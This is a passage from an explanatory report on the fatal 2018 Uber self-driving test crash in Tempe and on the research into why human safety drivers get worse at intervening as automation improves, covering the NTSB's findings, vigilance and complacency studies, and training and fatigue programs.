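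Independent tests still support the main finding. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at up to 37 mph.

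The warning, unlike the AEB, depended on the driver reacting quickly, so it might not have been enough on its own. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 157 feet away and needed about 72 feet to stop, so a driver would have had roughly 1.3 seconds to look up, understand the situation and get the brakes working. The distracted drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator needed about 2 seconds just to start braking.

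### How much time an attentive driver had

The NTSB counted the driver's time to react from when the car reached a straight section of road, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet from the crash site. Herzberg had just entered the lane to the car's left, and investigators concluded that she would have been within an attentive driver's normal field of search. They did not count from the earlier radar detection because the car was still coming to the end of a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lanes.

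Stopping from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 2.1 seconds. The NTSB subtracted this from the 3.9 seconds and reported that the driver had 1.9 seconds to begin braking (the difference is 1.8, so the investigators presumably used unrounded figures). The driver had 3.5 seconds if the count starts at the first radar detection.

This method underestimates the time available. The car took 3.9 seconds to reach Herzberg at nearly full speed, but a braking car covers less ground each second. At 44 mph, the car would travel about 136 feet in 2.1 seconds, but it needed only about 70 feet to stop. The driver could therefore have waited to brake until the car was about 70 feet away, 1.1 seconds from impact at full speed.

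The earlier formula for a sudden hazard, D/v − v/(2a), gives a time budget of 2.7 seconds for a distance (D) of 243 feet, a speed (v) of 44 mph and a deceleration (a) of 0.92 g. Replacing D/v with the recorded 3.9 seconds gives 2.8 seconds, because the car slowed slightly before impact.

| Start of the clock | NTSB's method | Using stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| First radar detection, 350 feet away | 3.5 s | 4.3 to 4.5 s |
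| End of the curve, 243 feet away | 1.9 s | 2.7 to 2.8 s |

Allowing 0.3 seconds for brake lag, a driver who began looking for hazards at the end of the curve would have had about 2.4 seconds to see Herzberg and press the pedal. That is twice the average time Gold and colleagues' manual drivers took, and about the same as Zhang and colleagues' average for conditions without a takeover request, which included some distracted people. A typical alert driver could have stopped, but a slow one might not have.

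A driver who waited to see whether the car would brake had less time to stop it. If the ADS normally braked at 3 m/s², it would have started about 212 feet from Herzberg. From that point, the brakes had to take hold within 2.2 seconds to stop the car in time, so the driver had 1.9 seconds to press the pedal, allowing for brake lag. If the brakes had taken hold half a second too late, the car would have reached the impact point at about 30 mph.

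Vasquez looked back at the road about one second before the crash, when the car was roughly 60 feet from the point of impact. Even full braking at that instant could not have stopped it in time.

### The dispute over whether she could have stopped

Tempe police also concluded that the crash was avoidable. According to AP's *Police: Backup driver in fatal Uber crash was distracted*, officers calculated that an attentive driver could have reacted 143 feet before impact and stopped 42.6 feet short of Herzberg. The driver would have had to react and stop within about 100 feet. Braking alone takes about 70 feet, which leaves only half a second to react.

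Marc Green, who writes about human factors in road crashes, traces this half-second in *Death By Uber Part 2* to the police analysis of the video from inside the car. Officers measured from the first frame in which Vasquez's eyes were open and directed above the dashboard to when the image blurred at impact. Green objects that she had not yet responded when the measurement ended. The police also cited expected reaction times of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. A driver who started from 143 feet away and took 1.25 seconds to react would still have hit Herzberg at about 15 mph.

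The 143-foot figure is also questionable. Four days after the crash, an officer drove the car toward a colleague standing in the road with a bicycle and first saw her from 637 feet away. The police then reduced that distance to 143 feet because people differ and the officer was expecting a pedestrian. Green points out that when the car was 637 feet away in the actual crash, Herzberg was probably still on the median. He applies the same reductions to 350 feet, the distance at the first radar detection, and gets 79 feet, which is too short for any driver to have stopped.

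Herzberg was 350 feet away when radar detected her, but that calculation starts its reductions there, as if a person could not have seen her from farther away. The NTSB's findings do not support that assumption. The agency found that the driver had a clear view from the moment of detection until impact and that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough. A later police lighting study also concluded that she would have been easy to see without headlights, Phoenix New Times reported.

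Green's better argument is about how people notice things. When a pedestrian and a car are on course to collide, the angle between them stays nearly constant, so the pedestrian barely moves across the driver's view. Green believes that Herzberg would have become conspicuous only in the last 0.5 to 0.75 seconds before impact, and that many normal drivers would have hit her. He adds that a person supervising automation expects the car to deal with hazards and may respond more slowly than an ordinary driver. The time-budget formula doesn't account for either effect.

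The driver may not have needed to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg. According to Phoenix New Times, police calculated that braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, and she needed only 2.1 feet to clear the car. At that walking speed, however, slowing just enough to let her pass, rather than stopping, adds only about 0.15 seconds to the time available.

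The NTSB was more cautious than the police. It found that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The corrected arithmetic supports that conclusion but doesn't show that every attentive driver would have succeeded.

### What the driver was doing and what Uber knew

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB counted 23 downward glances in the nearly three minutes before the crash, and seven of them lasted at least 3 seconds. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same section of Mill Avenue. Her last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

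Vasquez was not watching the road, but the evidence conflicts on what she was doing instead. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television program throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers recorded the car's behavior, but its data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Green's *Death By Uber 4* reports that she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work.

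Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one noting events on a laptop. The company then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Vasquez had started her training in the second seat and began working alone on October 25. The NTSB concluded that the change removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention. It also gave the remaining driver a reason to look away from the road.

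Uber prohibited phone use and had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy this way between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

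Uber should have realized from the 18 violations that its rule was not enough. The company could not know how many other drivers were using phones, because it checked so few recordings. Its self-driving division also had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

### Cause and blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed by leading to poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that often occurs when an automated system rarely fails. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transportation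 department provided insufficient oversight.

Green finds this ranking inconsistent. The NTSB agreed that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber had given Vasquez that task, yet it named her as the probable cause. He argues that safety agencies tend to name the last person who could have changed the outcome as the cause, even though Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash.

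The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" does not assign legal fault. Vasquez also chose to stream a program while supervising the test car, which is different from an involuntary lapse of attention, and she knew the rule against phones. But for preventing another crash, her choice matters less than Uber's failure to detect her streaming on earlier drives. The NTSB took the same approach in its six recommendations, which called on regulators to require and review safety plans and on Uber to finish a formal safety management system. None concerned the perception software or the conduct of individual drivers.

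Koopman made a similar distinction two weeks after the crash. In *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing* (2018), he wrote that people were debating the wrong problem when they asked whether autonomy was safe for the road. He thought the lesson was about how testing is supervised. Fixing how Uber's software tracked pedestrians would prevent a repeat of this failure, but the next prototype will have a different one, and the public still needs protection from it.

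The braking rules belong partly to both sides of this distinction, because they were part of the software but also determined how much help the driver would get when the rest of it failed. The same is true of the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Either better supervision of Vasquez or a car that braked when she did not might have prevented the crash.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. Phoenix New Times reported that the Yavapai County Attorney's office found that Uber had not committed a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on July 28, 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving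 Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* explained that the plea agreement allowed the offense to become a misdemeanor if she completed the probation.

### What changed afterward

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and at no more than 25 mph.

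Uber put a second person back in the car and limited each driver to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a mandatory break after two. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also set up a separate safety department.

Engineers also changed the car. Volvo's warning and AEB systems now stayed on while the ADS was driving. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so both of the original obstacles to keeping Volvo's systems on had been solvable. The ADS now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

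Uber then ran data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. In the simulation, the ADS identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision. This is a useful check on the repair, but the engineers already knew which failure they had to fix. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression. That result came from driving at up to 25 mph, so it is weak evidence about the 45 mph roads that Uber had designed action suppression for.

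Driving more slowly gives an attentive driver more time to brake, but only if the driver is willing to act before knowing that the car has failed. At 25 mph, a driver who saw a pedestrian 243 feet ahead would have 6.0 seconds to begin effective braking, compared with 2.7 seconds at 44 mph. A driver who waited for the ADS to brake at its normal point would have only 1.2 seconds at 25 mph, compared with 2.2 seconds at 44 mph.

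Pennsylvania's transportation department published testing guidance in July 2018 that drew on the crash. For tests above 25 mph, it asked companies to use a second person or give a lone driver enhanced training. Arizona had regulated testing more lightly from the start. Its oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had on the night of the crash.

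## Why do people get worse at intervening as the automation gets better?

Safety drivers become less prepared to take over as the automation improves. A driver whose car made a mistake ten minutes ago is ready for another one, but after months without a serious failure, the same driver may look away more often, respond more slowly, or assume that the car has detected a hazard that it has missed. Researchers call this an irony of automation, after a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

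People get worse at intervening for several reasons, which need different remedies. For example, a rest break may restore a driver's attention, but it won't help a driver who is looking at an obstacle and expects the car to brake.

### Watching for rare events

Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive for long periods while waiting for rare and unpredictable events. *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on vigilance and driving, traces the subject to Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. People who watch for infrequent targets detect fewer of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off. If safety drivers follow the same pattern, most of their decline occurs long before the break that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends for every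 two hours of automated driving.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had participants ride in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and took longer to respond to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, although they had nothing to do but watch.

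In a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, mostly young students, the researchers tried to find out why. The simulated car traveled at 60 mph through fog and passed vehicles stopped at intersections, each visible for about a third of a second. About one vehicle in 19 stuck out 15 inches into the lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one. They detected more of these hazards in the first 10 minutes than in any later 10-minute period. They also did worse when the vehicles came every two seconds instead of every four, and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on.

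These results suggest that monitoring overloads people's attention. *Underload on the Road* supports the opposite explanation, that attention drifts because people have too little to do. The explanation a company accepts would determine whether it gives the driver extra tasks to prevent boredom or takes tasks away to prevent overload.

Participants in the follow-up also raised fewer false alarms over time, so they may have missed some hazards because they had become more reluctant to press the button. Still, detection declined even though hazards appeared every 38 or 75 seconds on average, far more often than a car on public roads should fail dangerously. This casts doubt on the idea that frequent failures keep people alert.

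Pressing a button when a parked car sticks out is not much like supervising a self-driving car in traffic. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on vigilance in driving and found that the tasks used had little in common with classic laboratory vigilance tasks. They concluded that researchers still did not know what vigilance consists of on real roads.

Road tests have produced conflicting results. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with and without Level 2 automation, while responding to a separate detection task. Their performance on the task declined more over time with the automation on. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation*, participants also responded more slowly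 and missed more signals under Level 2 automation, but the researchers took this as a sign that they were paying more attention to the road.

A slow response to an extra signal can mean either that the driver is less alert or that the driver is busy watching traffic. The AAA Foundation's researchers had a second measure, a brain rhythm called parietal alpha, which also suggested greater attention to the road. Both findings could be correct, because Biondi and colleagues measured change over time, while the AAA Foundation's result compares manual and automated driving overall. People may watch an automated car closely at first and then lose alertness faster than they would when driving themselves.

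### Relying on a car that has worked so far

The vigilance decrement occurs within a single drive, but complacency can build over months as the driver learns that checking the car's behavior almost never reveals a problem. DeLucia suggested in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that people may become complacent as they get used to the car doing the driving.

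A safety driver who covers 120 miles per shift catches a failure on most working days if the car fails dangerously every 100 miles. If it fails every 10,000 miles, the driver sees a failure about once every 83 working days. At one failure per 80,000 miles, the rate Google once reported for interventions, a driver could work for more than two years without seeing one. Each uneventful shift is accurate evidence that the car is reliable, but it doesn't help the driver predict when the car will fail.

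Complacency can develop much faster than that. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied 106 drivers in three experiments on a Swedish test track. The drivers supervised a Volvo XC90 that drove itself smoothly behind a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved to reveal either a stationary inflatable replica of a car or a full garbage bag in the lane.

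In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people to supervise the car but gave them no reminders to watch the road. Eleven looked away for more than 8 seconds, and the longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed because the car braked by itself, but only one participant steered before the car braked. Sixteen neither intervened nor felt an impulse to, and the most common reason they gave was that they trusted the car.

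This is partly because the researchers had told participants that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip. Safety drivers are told the opposite, but when the car drives well, its behavior gives them the same impression.

Drivers also look at different things when the car drives itself. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), an eye-tracking study in a simulator, people kept their eyes on the road when driving manually but looked longer at the in-car display under automation.

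### Losing track of the traffic

Even a driver who notices a failure promptly may not know what to do. Swerving is safe only if the next lane is clear, and hard braking is safer if nobody is close behind. Choosing the right response takes situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is around the car, what it means and what will probably happen next. People who drive by hand keep this understanding current because they need it for every movement of the wheel, but someone supervising the automation can let it lapse without any immediate consequence.

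According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, one reason is that automated steering breaks the link by which drivers' eyes guide their hands. The paper cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers looked farther ahead when the car steered itself. When they took over to avoid an obstacle, they strayed farther sideways and had less time to spare before a collision than people who had been steering throughout.

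Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that found the same pattern across 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved, but operators knew less about the situation and had more trouble recovering when something failed.

A safety driver who has lost track of the traffic has little time to work out where everything is. In the earlier 30 mph example, a driver who took 0.8 seconds to act had only about 0.3 seconds to notice that the car wasn't braking. Checking a mirror would use up some of that time.

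### Expecting the car to act

The second and third Volvo experiments tested whether drivers who were watching the road would also act. The car no longer braked for the obstacle. To reduce the inattention they had seen in the first experiment, the researchers had a message appear behind the steering wheel if a driver looked away for too long. Half of the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go.

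Drivers also received better instructions. Drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their responsibility for safety. Drivers in the third took a 30-minute class with videos explaining that the car would not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer.

| Group | Instructions | Reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | Two-page manual | Eyes | 5 of 16 |
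| Third experiment, hands free | 30-minute class | Eyes | 7 of 30 |
| Third experiment, hands on wheel | 30-minute class | Eyes and hands | 9 of 30 |

The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle. The groups are too small to show whether the class or the hands-on-wheel rule made any difference.

The drivers had some time to respond. They could first see the obstacle from about 206 meters away, roughly 11 seconds before reaching it, but the lead car soon hid it again. When the lead car swerved, the obstacle reappeared about 60 meters ahead, or 3.1 seconds away at 70 km/h. By the earlier formula for a sudden hazard, a driver braking at 8 m/s² then had about 1.9 seconds before the brakes had to take hold. Drivers could also swerve, since there was no other traffic, and most avoided the obstacle that way.

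Many of those who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, which Victor and colleagues call an expectation mismatch. One driver said afterward that they had been about to steer but thought the car would. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for the others.

This is a serious problem for any supervisor who waits to see whether the car will brake. Drivers in the third experiment had been told in class that the car would not respond to objects in the road, but half an hour of faultless automated driving seems to have outweighed that lesson for some of them.

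Experiencing a failure did not reliably correct the expectation either. In the second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. The drivers who hit the bag may have regained their trust within those 15 minutes, or they may have learned only that the car could drift, not that it could fail to avoid an obstacle.

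### What hands on the wheel add

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the video of the 76 drivers and timed each step of their responses. In the third experiment, drivers who had to hold the wheel began steering a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.58 seconds for those whose hands were free. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that holding the wheel made drivers respond sooner.

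Trust predicted the response much better. The 26 drivers who reported low trust began steering a median of 1.91 seconds before the obstacle, and none of them crashed. The 46 who reported high trust began at 1.10 seconds, and 21 of them crashed. At 1.10 seconds, the car was about 21 meters from the obstacle and needed about 24 meters to stop, so a driver who had waited that long could avoid it only by swerving. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

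Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that high-trust drivers tolerated a faster approach because they were waiting for the car to act. They cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues that compared ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, with adaptive cruise control, which also brakes for the vehicle ahead. When the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who did not expect the car to brake.

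Attention still mattered. In another follow-up, Tivesten and colleagues found that about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead during the preceding 30 minutes. They were looking at the obstacle when they crashed, but some may not have followed the traffic closely enough to judge quickly how the situation was developing. Complacency and wrong expectations probably reinforce each other, because someone who is sure the car will cope has less reason to watch it.

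The experiments have important weaknesses. No group drove the same route by hand, so nobody knows how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. The drivers knew they were in a study on a closed track, and some said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. They also rated their trust after the event, when those who had crashed had a reason to say they had relied on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the link between trust and crashing does not show that trust caused the crashes.

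The finding about hands on the wheel also applies to only one kind of failure. Someone holding the wheel may resist a sudden wrong turn by reflex. In an earlier experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, drivers corrected a silent lane drift better when the car required them to hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to watch the road.

### Trained and paid supervisors

All 106 participants in the Volvo experiments worked for the company, but the researchers excluded its test drivers and anyone who developed automation. A professional safety driver knows that the prototype is unfinished, has usually trained for weeks and can lose the job for missing a hazard. Such a driver should therefore expect failures more than the participants did.

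A professional also has much longer to become complacent. The Volvo drivers supervised the car for half an hour, while the driver in the Tempe crash had covered her test route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The closest recent evidence is *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025), which studied all eight safety operators of three automated shuttle buses in Linköping, Sweden. The operators were professional bus drivers with four days of extra training, and managers had picked them for their health and dedication. The shuttles had been running for more than a year when the researchers recorded where the operators looked.

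For each of six places along the route, such as intersections and bus stops, the researchers decided before collecting data where an operator needed to look. During the first and last hours of a shift, the operators skipped 21% of the necessary glances to the left, 38% of those to the right and 58% of those to the rear. They rarely skipped a necessary glance ahead, except at a right turn where the shuttle had to give way, and there they skipped 13% to 21%. They spent 3% of their time looking at their phones, which they used for some work tasks.

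Fatigue doesn't seem to be the explanation. Most operators reported being alert, and they divided their glances almost the same way at the start and end of the shift. In a separate two-month study of the site, operators slept less than six hours before 27% of shifts but reported being sleepy on only about 1%. Ahlström and colleagues think the operators may have relied too much on the vehicle, been unable to sustain attention, or both. They regard the site as a best case because the employer managed schedules and rest carefully.

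These figures do not measure missed failures. The operators may have seen some things in peripheral vision, and the shuttles moved at about 13 km/h (8 mph), which made a late glance less dangerous than in a robotaxi. The researchers didn't record the same people driving a city bus, so some of the skipped glances may be ordinary habits of bus drivers. No harmful event occurred during the recordings, but Ahlström and colleagues mention reports from other days of shuttles running red lights and hitting obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors, so the operators evidently didn't catch every failure.

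Professionals can find supervising automation stressful. Bus drivers interviewed for *It's not just a matter of getting technology into buses* expected that supervising an automated bus could be challenging. The paper also cites a study by Monéger and colleagues in which shuttle supervisors felt tense, especially when the vehicle failed to detect obstacles. This fits the idea that visible failures keep supervisors tense, and that the tension may fade as engineers fix those failures.

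The evidence on professionals therefore supports the general concern. Even rested, conscientious supervisors who were selected and trained for the job can fail to look everywhere they should. But none of these studies measured how often a professional misses a silent failure that would cause a crash, so they don't show how large the problem is.

### Koopman and Osyk's safety argument

That missing number is central to the safety argument of Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Koopman and Osyk treat the person and the test car as one system and set three conditions for a credible safety case:

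1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor manages the failure adequately, since a prompt but wrong response can also end in a crash.
3. The car fails in a pattern that a person can supervise.

The third condition is unusual. Koopman and Osyk argue that the frequency and type of failures have to suit the supervision, so fewer failures are not always better. A supervisor gets practice and some time to respond if the car often brakes a little late, but gets neither if it drives perfectly for a month and then steers into oncoming traffic.

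They divide the frequency of failures into five regions.

| How the ADS fails | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|
| Frequently and dangerously, perhaps every few seconds | The supervisor should end the test, and the car should not be on public roads |
| Moderately often, but it works or fails harmlessly most of the time | The supervisor expects another failure soon and tends to stay attentive; the main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue |
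| Infrequently | The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to be dangerous |
| Very infrequently, and it detects most failures and warns the person | Even a fairly disengaged supervisor may cope if the warning comes early enough |
| Almost never | The supervisor is there in case the car is less reliable than expected, and it is hard to know how well that person would respond |

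Koopman and Osyk call the dangerous middle region the "valley of degraded supervision," which a company enters by improving its software. They warn that it is a mistake to relax supervision as the car improves, though that is the natural response. Supervision needs to become more rigorous as failures become less frequent, until the car on its own is nearly as safe as a human driver.

### How a better car can crash more often

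If the car fails f times per mile and the supervisor misses a fraction m of those failures, the expected number of crashes per mile is

crash rate = f × m

This assumes that every missed failure causes a crash and that interventions never cause one. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Failures | Share missed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
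| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| 1 per 500,000 miles | 1 in 4 | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

Between the first row and the second, the software becomes 100 times more reliable, but the supervisor becomes 200 times more likely to miss a failure, so the crash rate doubles. In the third row, the supervisor misses a quarter of all failures, but failures are so rare that the crash rate is lower than in the first row.

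Better software makes testing safer only when the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. In the second row, the improved car would be safer than the original if its supervisor missed fewer than 1 failure in 100. The valley has to end because the miss rate can't exceed 100%. A car that fails once per million miles will crash at most once per million miles, even if the supervisor misses every failure.

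Koopman and Osyk's curves are also hypothetical. They drew one for a supervisor who copes well and one for a supervisor who copes poorly, and only the second has a stretch where the test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. The experiments on vigilance and expectations give good reason to think that the miss rate rises as failures become rarer, but they don't show that it rises fast enough to increase the number of crashes.

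The Volvo result cannot settle this. If supervisors missed 28% of failures in a car that failed every 10,000 miles, it would crash about every 36,000 miles. But the 28% comes from a test in which amateurs met one sudden, difficult obstacle after half an hour, and many real failures are easier to catch.

### The data that would settle it

To replace the hypothetical curves, a company would have to record how often its car needs a person to prevent a crash, and how often that person acts too late or not at all. It would need both figures for each major stage of the software and each type of failure, because a supervisor may catch nearly every late stop at a red light but miss half of all sudden swerves. Disengagement reports do not provide these figures, because a takeover appears in the log, but a failure that the driver missed and that ended harmlessly may leave no record unless engineers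 search the sensor data for it.

Very low miss rates also take many observations to confirm. If a supervisor catches n failures in a row, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore requires catching about 30,000 failures in a row, while confirming one below 1 in 50 requires about 150. At the failure rates in the first two rows of the example, a company would need to drive 3 million and 1.5 million miles, respectively. Large developers can drive that far, but their software and drivers change along the way.

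A company could collect data faster by deliberately making the car fail on a closed track, but frequent staged failures teach the driver to expect them. For example, in the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car silently headed for a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had told participants to intervene when it behaved unsafely. Such a design can show how people intervene, but not how they behave after months with a car that almost never fails. To measure that, a company would have to stage failures rarely and without warning during ordinary shifts, and would get only a few observations per driver each year.

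## Can training, a second crew member and monitoring keep the driver ready?

A company can do far more to keep its safety drivers alert than Uber did before the Tempe crash. It can hire people with good records, rehearse failures with them on a closed track, keep their turns at the wheel short, seat a colleague beside them, film their eyes, and have a supervisor act on the resulting alerts. Much of the discouraging evidence about human supervision comes from people who lacked this support. The driver in Tempe worked alone, and apparently nobody reviewed her recordings. The participants in the Volvo experiments were amateurs with at most 30 minutes of training.

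Waymo's injury record around Phoenix also supports running a careful program, but it doesn't show how many failures the drivers missed or which measures kept them alert. Some measures have much better evidence than others.

### Selection and drills

Under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2019 code, companies should hire people who have held a license for at least three years and have no serious traffic violations in that time. Candidates take a driving evaluation and a drug test. Recruiters check for criminal convictions and look for a "safety mindset," meaning an interest in new technology without naive confidence in it.

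Training then moves through several stages:

1. Trainees drive by hand on a closed course, where they practice evasive maneuvers and learn to recognize lapses in their own attention. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before going further.
2. In the classroom, they study the ADS, including the strengths and weaknesses of each sensor.
3. Back on the closed course, they supervise the ADS in scripted encounters where the instructors know how it will behave.
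4. In fault-injection drills, instructors create situations that the ADS can't handle or run it in a degraded state, so the trainee has to intervene.
5. Trainees who pass another written test and a closed-course assessment begin supervised work on public roads, sometimes in the passenger seat.

Refresher courses repeat the drills because drivers rarely use these skills on the road.

There is some evidence that practice helps. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, people responded about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. But practice with one kind of failure may not prepare a driver for another, so drills should cover many kinds. Some of the Volvo drivers hit the obstacle even after the car had drifted out of its lane.

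A drill with staged failures can't show how a driver will perform after months of uneventful shifts. It also gives only a rough measure of one person's skill. A trainee who catches all 20 staged failures could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A company can pool its drivers' results to get a better estimate for the group, but the drivers will still be expecting trouble during the drills.

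The case for strict selection rests more on judgment. A clean driving record suggests that someone drives well, but watching a machine drive well for hours is a different task. The shuttle operators in Linköping were carefully chosen and still skipped many of the glances they needed to make.

Companies in China use similar criteria. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. All said their employers valued long driving experience, quick responses and good habits. Eight of the drivers had driven taxis, and 16 had found driving work through gig platforms.

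These drivers preferred practice to theory and learning from colleagues to formal lessons. They learned more readily from trying and failing than from smooth runs. These findings favor drills over lectures, although a preference for a teaching method doesn't prove that it works better.

### Short turns and rest

Waymo's early testing shows how badly people can supervise an automated car without a good program. In 2012 and 2013, Waymo, then Google's self-driving project, let employees who had not helped develop the system take test cars on freeways. The system drove within its lane and needed constant supervision. The employees had two hours of training and knew that the system was experimental and that Google was monitoring them.

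*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which every participant had shown clear inattention by the end. Some used personal devices extensively, and some fell asleep for extended periods. Incautious behavior appeared in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes. These effects were evident within two weeks.

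Longer sessions allow more time for lapses, so they would contain more of them even if people's attention never declined. If the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and a lapse was equally likely in every minute, a 45-minute session would contain a lapse about 41% of the time, and a session would have to last about 93 minutes to reach 66%. Unless the long sessions averaged about an hour and a half, people probably became more careless as they went on.

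Swapping drivers every half hour reduces the total number of lapses only if lapses become more frequent the longer a person keeps watch, as they seem to have done in Google's trial and in the laboratory studies of vigilance.

The evidence therefore supports short turns but doesn't identify the right length. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers, and it refers companies to limits from other jobs. In the United States, these range from eight or nine hours of flying for pilots to 12 hours for train crews. After the Tempe crash, Uber set a limit of four hours behind the wheel.

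Waymo's current program treats fatigue as a hazard to manage before, during and after each drive. Favaro and colleagues distinguish between internal fatigue, which comes mostly from poor sleep, and task-related fatigue, which comes from the work. The two can add up, and even a well-rested driver can become tired from watching the car drive itself.

The framework has three parts, which are preventing fatigue, monitoring for it, and reducing the risk when it appears. Waymo groups 20 countermeasures under five headings:

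- continued education
- awareness and reporting
- real-time assessment of vigilance
- supplemental engagement, which seems to include giving the driver an interactive mental task
- adaptive scheduling

Real-time assessment matters because drivers' alertness can decline well before they feel sleepy. A company that relies on drivers to report their own fatigue will miss some of it. The case for supplemental engagement is less clear, because researchers disagree about whether monitoring bores people or overloads them.

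Favaro and colleagues consider the framework valid and useful after more than ten years of operations, but acknowledge that researchers have not settled how well different countermeasures work. They designed it mostly for involuntary lapses. A driver who decides to stream television needs a different remedy, as does an alert driver who sees an obstacle but expects the car to brake.

### What a camera can catch

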